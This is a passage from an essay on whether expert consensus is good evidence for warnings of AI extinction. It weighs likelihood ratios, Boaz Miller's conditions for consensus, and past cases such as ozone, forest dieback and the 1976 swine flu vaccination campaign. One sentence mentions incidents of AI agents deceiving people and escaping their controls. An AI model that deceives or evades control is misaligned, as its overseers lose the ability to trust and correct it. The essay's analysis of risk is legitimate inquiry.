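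| Specialists' reaction (illustrative figures) | Chance of it if the warning is sound | Chance of it if unsound | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | 80% | 40% | 2 | 3.9% |
| Concern, with shared sources | 80% | 70% | 1.1 | 2.3% |
| Dismissal | 20% | 60% | 0.33 | 0.7% |
| Dismissal, with shared sources | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 1.3% |

With the first pair of figures, dismissal cuts belief to a third, a larger change than the doubling that concern produces. Someone who had assumed that AI researchers dismissed the extinction warning, as economists dismissed Ehrlich's forecast, should therefore raise their belief from 0.7 percent to 3.9 percent, nearly sixfold, on learning that the researchers are concerned. If the researchers share their sources, belief should rise only from 1.3 to 2.3 percent.

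A person's starting probability matters more than the difference in expert support. With a likelihood ratio of 2, someone who starts at 0.1 percent ends at 0.2 percent, and someone who starts at 20 percent ends at 33 percent. Proportionally, they disagree almost as much as before, so expert support can't settle an argument between people who started with very different probabilities.

Nobody knows whether 40 percent or 70 percent is closer to the truth, but the AI researchers' claim is mild, which favors the higher figure. If 5 percent is partly a stock reply, many researchers would give it whether or not the danger was real. If researchers called extinction nearly certain, that would be much stronger evidence, because they would seldom say so if the danger weren't real.

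Readers also risk counting the same evidence twice. Someone who has studied Christiano's reasons and adjusted their belief accordingly shouldn't adjust it again by the full amount on finding that a hundred other researchers accept those reasons. The researchers' agreement is some further evidence, because they may have checked for mistakes the reader would miss, but it doesn't add new arguments.

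### When agreement is evidence

Boaz Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, argues that an outsider may infer that a claim is true from researchers' agreement on it only if knowledge is the best explanation of that agreement. The researchers might instead have been lucky, shared a bias, or agreed in public for some other purpose.

Miller's example of agreement for another purpose is the National Academy of Sciences' 1956 report on radiation. The leading geneticists who wrote it hid serious disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and they thought the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty. The academy reports on population may also conceal disagreement.

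Miller proposes three conditions that make knowledge the most likely explanation for agreement, each of which a group can meet to varying degrees. One is that the people who agree mean the same thing and accept the same standards of evidence. He doubts that the 1994 UN population conference in Cairo met this condition, because delegates may have agreed by leaving terms such as "reproductive rights" open to different interpretations.

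Surveys have a similar weakness. Miller uses the philosopher Steve Fuller's distinction between an essential consensus, which a group reaches using shared standards, and an accidental one, in which people happen to hold the same belief for their own reasons. Fuller's standard example of an accidental consensus is agreement among survey respondents, since pollsters don't check that everyone understood the question the same way, and a new wording can change the result. AI Impacts' survey fits this description well, because its answers also changed with the wording. The survey is good evidence that many researchers are concerned, but much weaker evidence that their concern is justified.

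Miller also requires that several different kinds of evidence appear to support the claim. Goldman had stressed that the people who agree should be independent of one another, but Miller finds this unsatisfactory. Scientists who criticize and build on each other's work become less independent, and usually more reliable. Two strangers who use the same faulty method will make the same mistake. One biologist who sees a pattern through two different types of microscope has better evidence that it is in the sample than ten biologists who see it through the same microscope, because a defect in the lens could mislead all ten.

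The economists who expected food production to keep up with population had several kinds of evidence. Grain prices had fallen for decades, new wheat varieties made better use of fertilizer, and exporting countries had idle farmland. These facts came from different sources, and any of them could have turned out otherwise. The case for extinction from AI depends more on a single line of reasoning about what very capable systems would do. A second, fairly new kind of evidence comes from incidents in which AI agents have deceived people or escaped their controls. These incidents show that some of the predicted behavior occurs, but only argument connects that behavior to human extinction.

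Miller's remaining condition is social diversity. He imagines a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, backed by several kinds of study, all paid for by tobacco companies. Each study might still look sound, but knowledge would no longer be the best explanation of the agreement. Funding and self-selection raise similar doubts about AI safety researchers. They raise fewer doubts about AI Impacts' survey respondents, since those educated in Asia were, if anything, more worried than the rest.

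Diversity doesn't guarantee that a consensus is correct, because different biases can favor the same wrong answer. From the mid-1950s, doctors agreed for about thirty years that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, even though specialists could examine patients and test treatments. Miller lists three unrelated reasons why the error lasted. A prominent scientist had published a paper in 1954 that seemed to refute the rival theory, which blamed bacteria. Accepted physiology suggested that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach. Drug companies earned more from antacids, which patients took for years, than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium to support the bacterial theory, and he later shared a Nobel prize for discovering its role in ulcers.

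AI researchers are much further from consensus about extinction than doctors were about ulcers. Miller thinks a consensus can exist despite some dissent, as with the claim that HIV causes AIDS, which only a few marginal figures reject. But the dissenters on AI extinction include LeCun, a prominent researcher, and AI Impacts' respondents ranged from seeing almost no danger to expecting disaster.

### Other warnings that specialists backed

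Ozone depletion is the best example of a warning that specialists got right. The chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland argued in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone there. Governments signed the first ozone treaty in March 1985, two months before British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol, which limited the gases, followed in 1987.

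*Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), reports that ozone-depleting substances above Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared. WMO expects the Antarctic ozone layer to recover by around 2066. At its worst, the 2025 hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010 (WMO, 2026). One mild year is weak evidence of recovery, and WMO (2025) attributed the small hole of 2024 partly to natural variation. But the damage to the ozone layer was real, and people could confirm it without waiting for a catastrophe.

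German forest scientists had less success with a warning about air pollution. Der Spiegel's *Forest Dieback, Spiegel Article Series* (1981) reported that experts saw a "time bomb" in the country's forests. Some scientists predicted that the spruce and fir of the Black Forest would die within ten years. The botanist Otto Kandler writes in *The air pollution/forest decline connection* that the idea won widespread acceptance among scientists, although many experienced foresters doubted it.

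Annual surveys from 1984 to 1992 found no rise in tree deaths. In the state of Baden-Württemberg, which includes the Black Forest, the volume of standing timber grew by almost 20 percent in twenty years. Cleaner air is unlikely to have saved the trees. Sulfur dioxide was still falling in the 1980s, but it had already fallen a long way before the warnings began, and levels of ozone, another suspected cause, didn't change. Dying forests would hardly have grown faster after such a small improvement. Kandler took part in the dispute and gives no count of the scientists who accepted the forecast, but this looks like a doom forecast that many specialists accepted and that failed.

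The swine flu warning of 1976 is harder to score. After an outbreak at an American army base killed one soldier, President Gerald Ford asked leading experts whether to vaccinate the whole country. They voted unanimously in favor, according to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. *Swine flu of 1976* (Bulletin of the World Health Organization, 2009) reports that some 40 million of about 200 million Americans received the vaccine and that no pandemic came. The government stopped the program after reports linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disease.

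Yet most members of the government's vaccine committee seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent. If so, they thought a pandemic was unlikely, and the fact that none occurred is only weak evidence against their estimates. Those estimates resemble AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk, and the case shows how a reasonable claim about risk can later look like a false alarm.

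The flu experts did make a mistake that Miller's conditions would have exposed. Three theories supported their concern: that pandemics come about every eleven years, that old strains return after sixty or seventy years, and that a new strain always causes a major epidemic. These looked like separate lines of evidence but relied heavily on the same few past pandemics. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the program afterward, warn in *Reflections* that expert panels tend toward "group think" and should have their logic checked by scientists from outside the field. They also wanted panels to state probabilities. They didn't expect the numbers to be precise, but experts who give different numbers have to explain what each is relying on.

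### The danger of choosing cases to fit

A defender of the AI warnings can cite ozone and American acid rain, where specialists were right, while a critic can cite German forests and swine flu, where they were wrong. Acid rain fits on both lists. Hansen and Tickner count it as a real danger because a 1996 American government assessment found damage to spruce and fir forests at high elevations, although most forests weren't known to have suffered. The claim that acid rain was a problem was right but the forecast of catastrophe was wrong, so whether it supports the defender or the critic depends on which claim they count.

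A systematic count of false alarms is of limited help. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 warnings that other writers had called false alarms and concluded that only four were. They counted a warning as a false alarm only if it had led regulators to act and later evidence showed with high confidence that the suspected risk was absent. About a third of the 88 warnings concerned real dangers, and roughly another third were still unresolved.

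These rules leave out some obvious false alarms. Large studies found no link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, but the scare didn't count because no regulator restricted the vaccine. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the study used questionable criteria to label highly uncertain risks as real. The study found four false alarms among the 88 cases, or about 5 percent. Among the cases it judged either real or false, the share is about 12 percent. The writers who compiled the original lists considered all 88 false alarms. None of these figures measures how often warnings in general are false, because the 88 cases came from people looking for false alarms. The count also doesn't separate warnings that specialists supported from the rest.

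A fairer test would select warnings by a rule set before anyone looked at the outcomes. Someone could take every warning of mass death that a majority of the relevant specialists endorsed between 1950 and 2000, sort the warnings by strength of claim, and check what happened. Nobody seems to have done this. Even good results would be hard to apply to extinction, because past extinction warnings can only have been false alarms or averted dangers, however well founded they were.

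A broader count that included warnings specialists rejected would include the famine forecast, which would improve the specialists' record. The forecast was unsound and most of the published specialists rejected it, which is a small piece of evidence that specialists don't endorse every alarm. In the worked example, that would be a reason to lower the 40 percent figure slightly, making specialist concern count for more. But those specialists had harvests to learn from, so their good judgment is a weaker guide to how well AI researchers can tell a real danger from an imaginary one.
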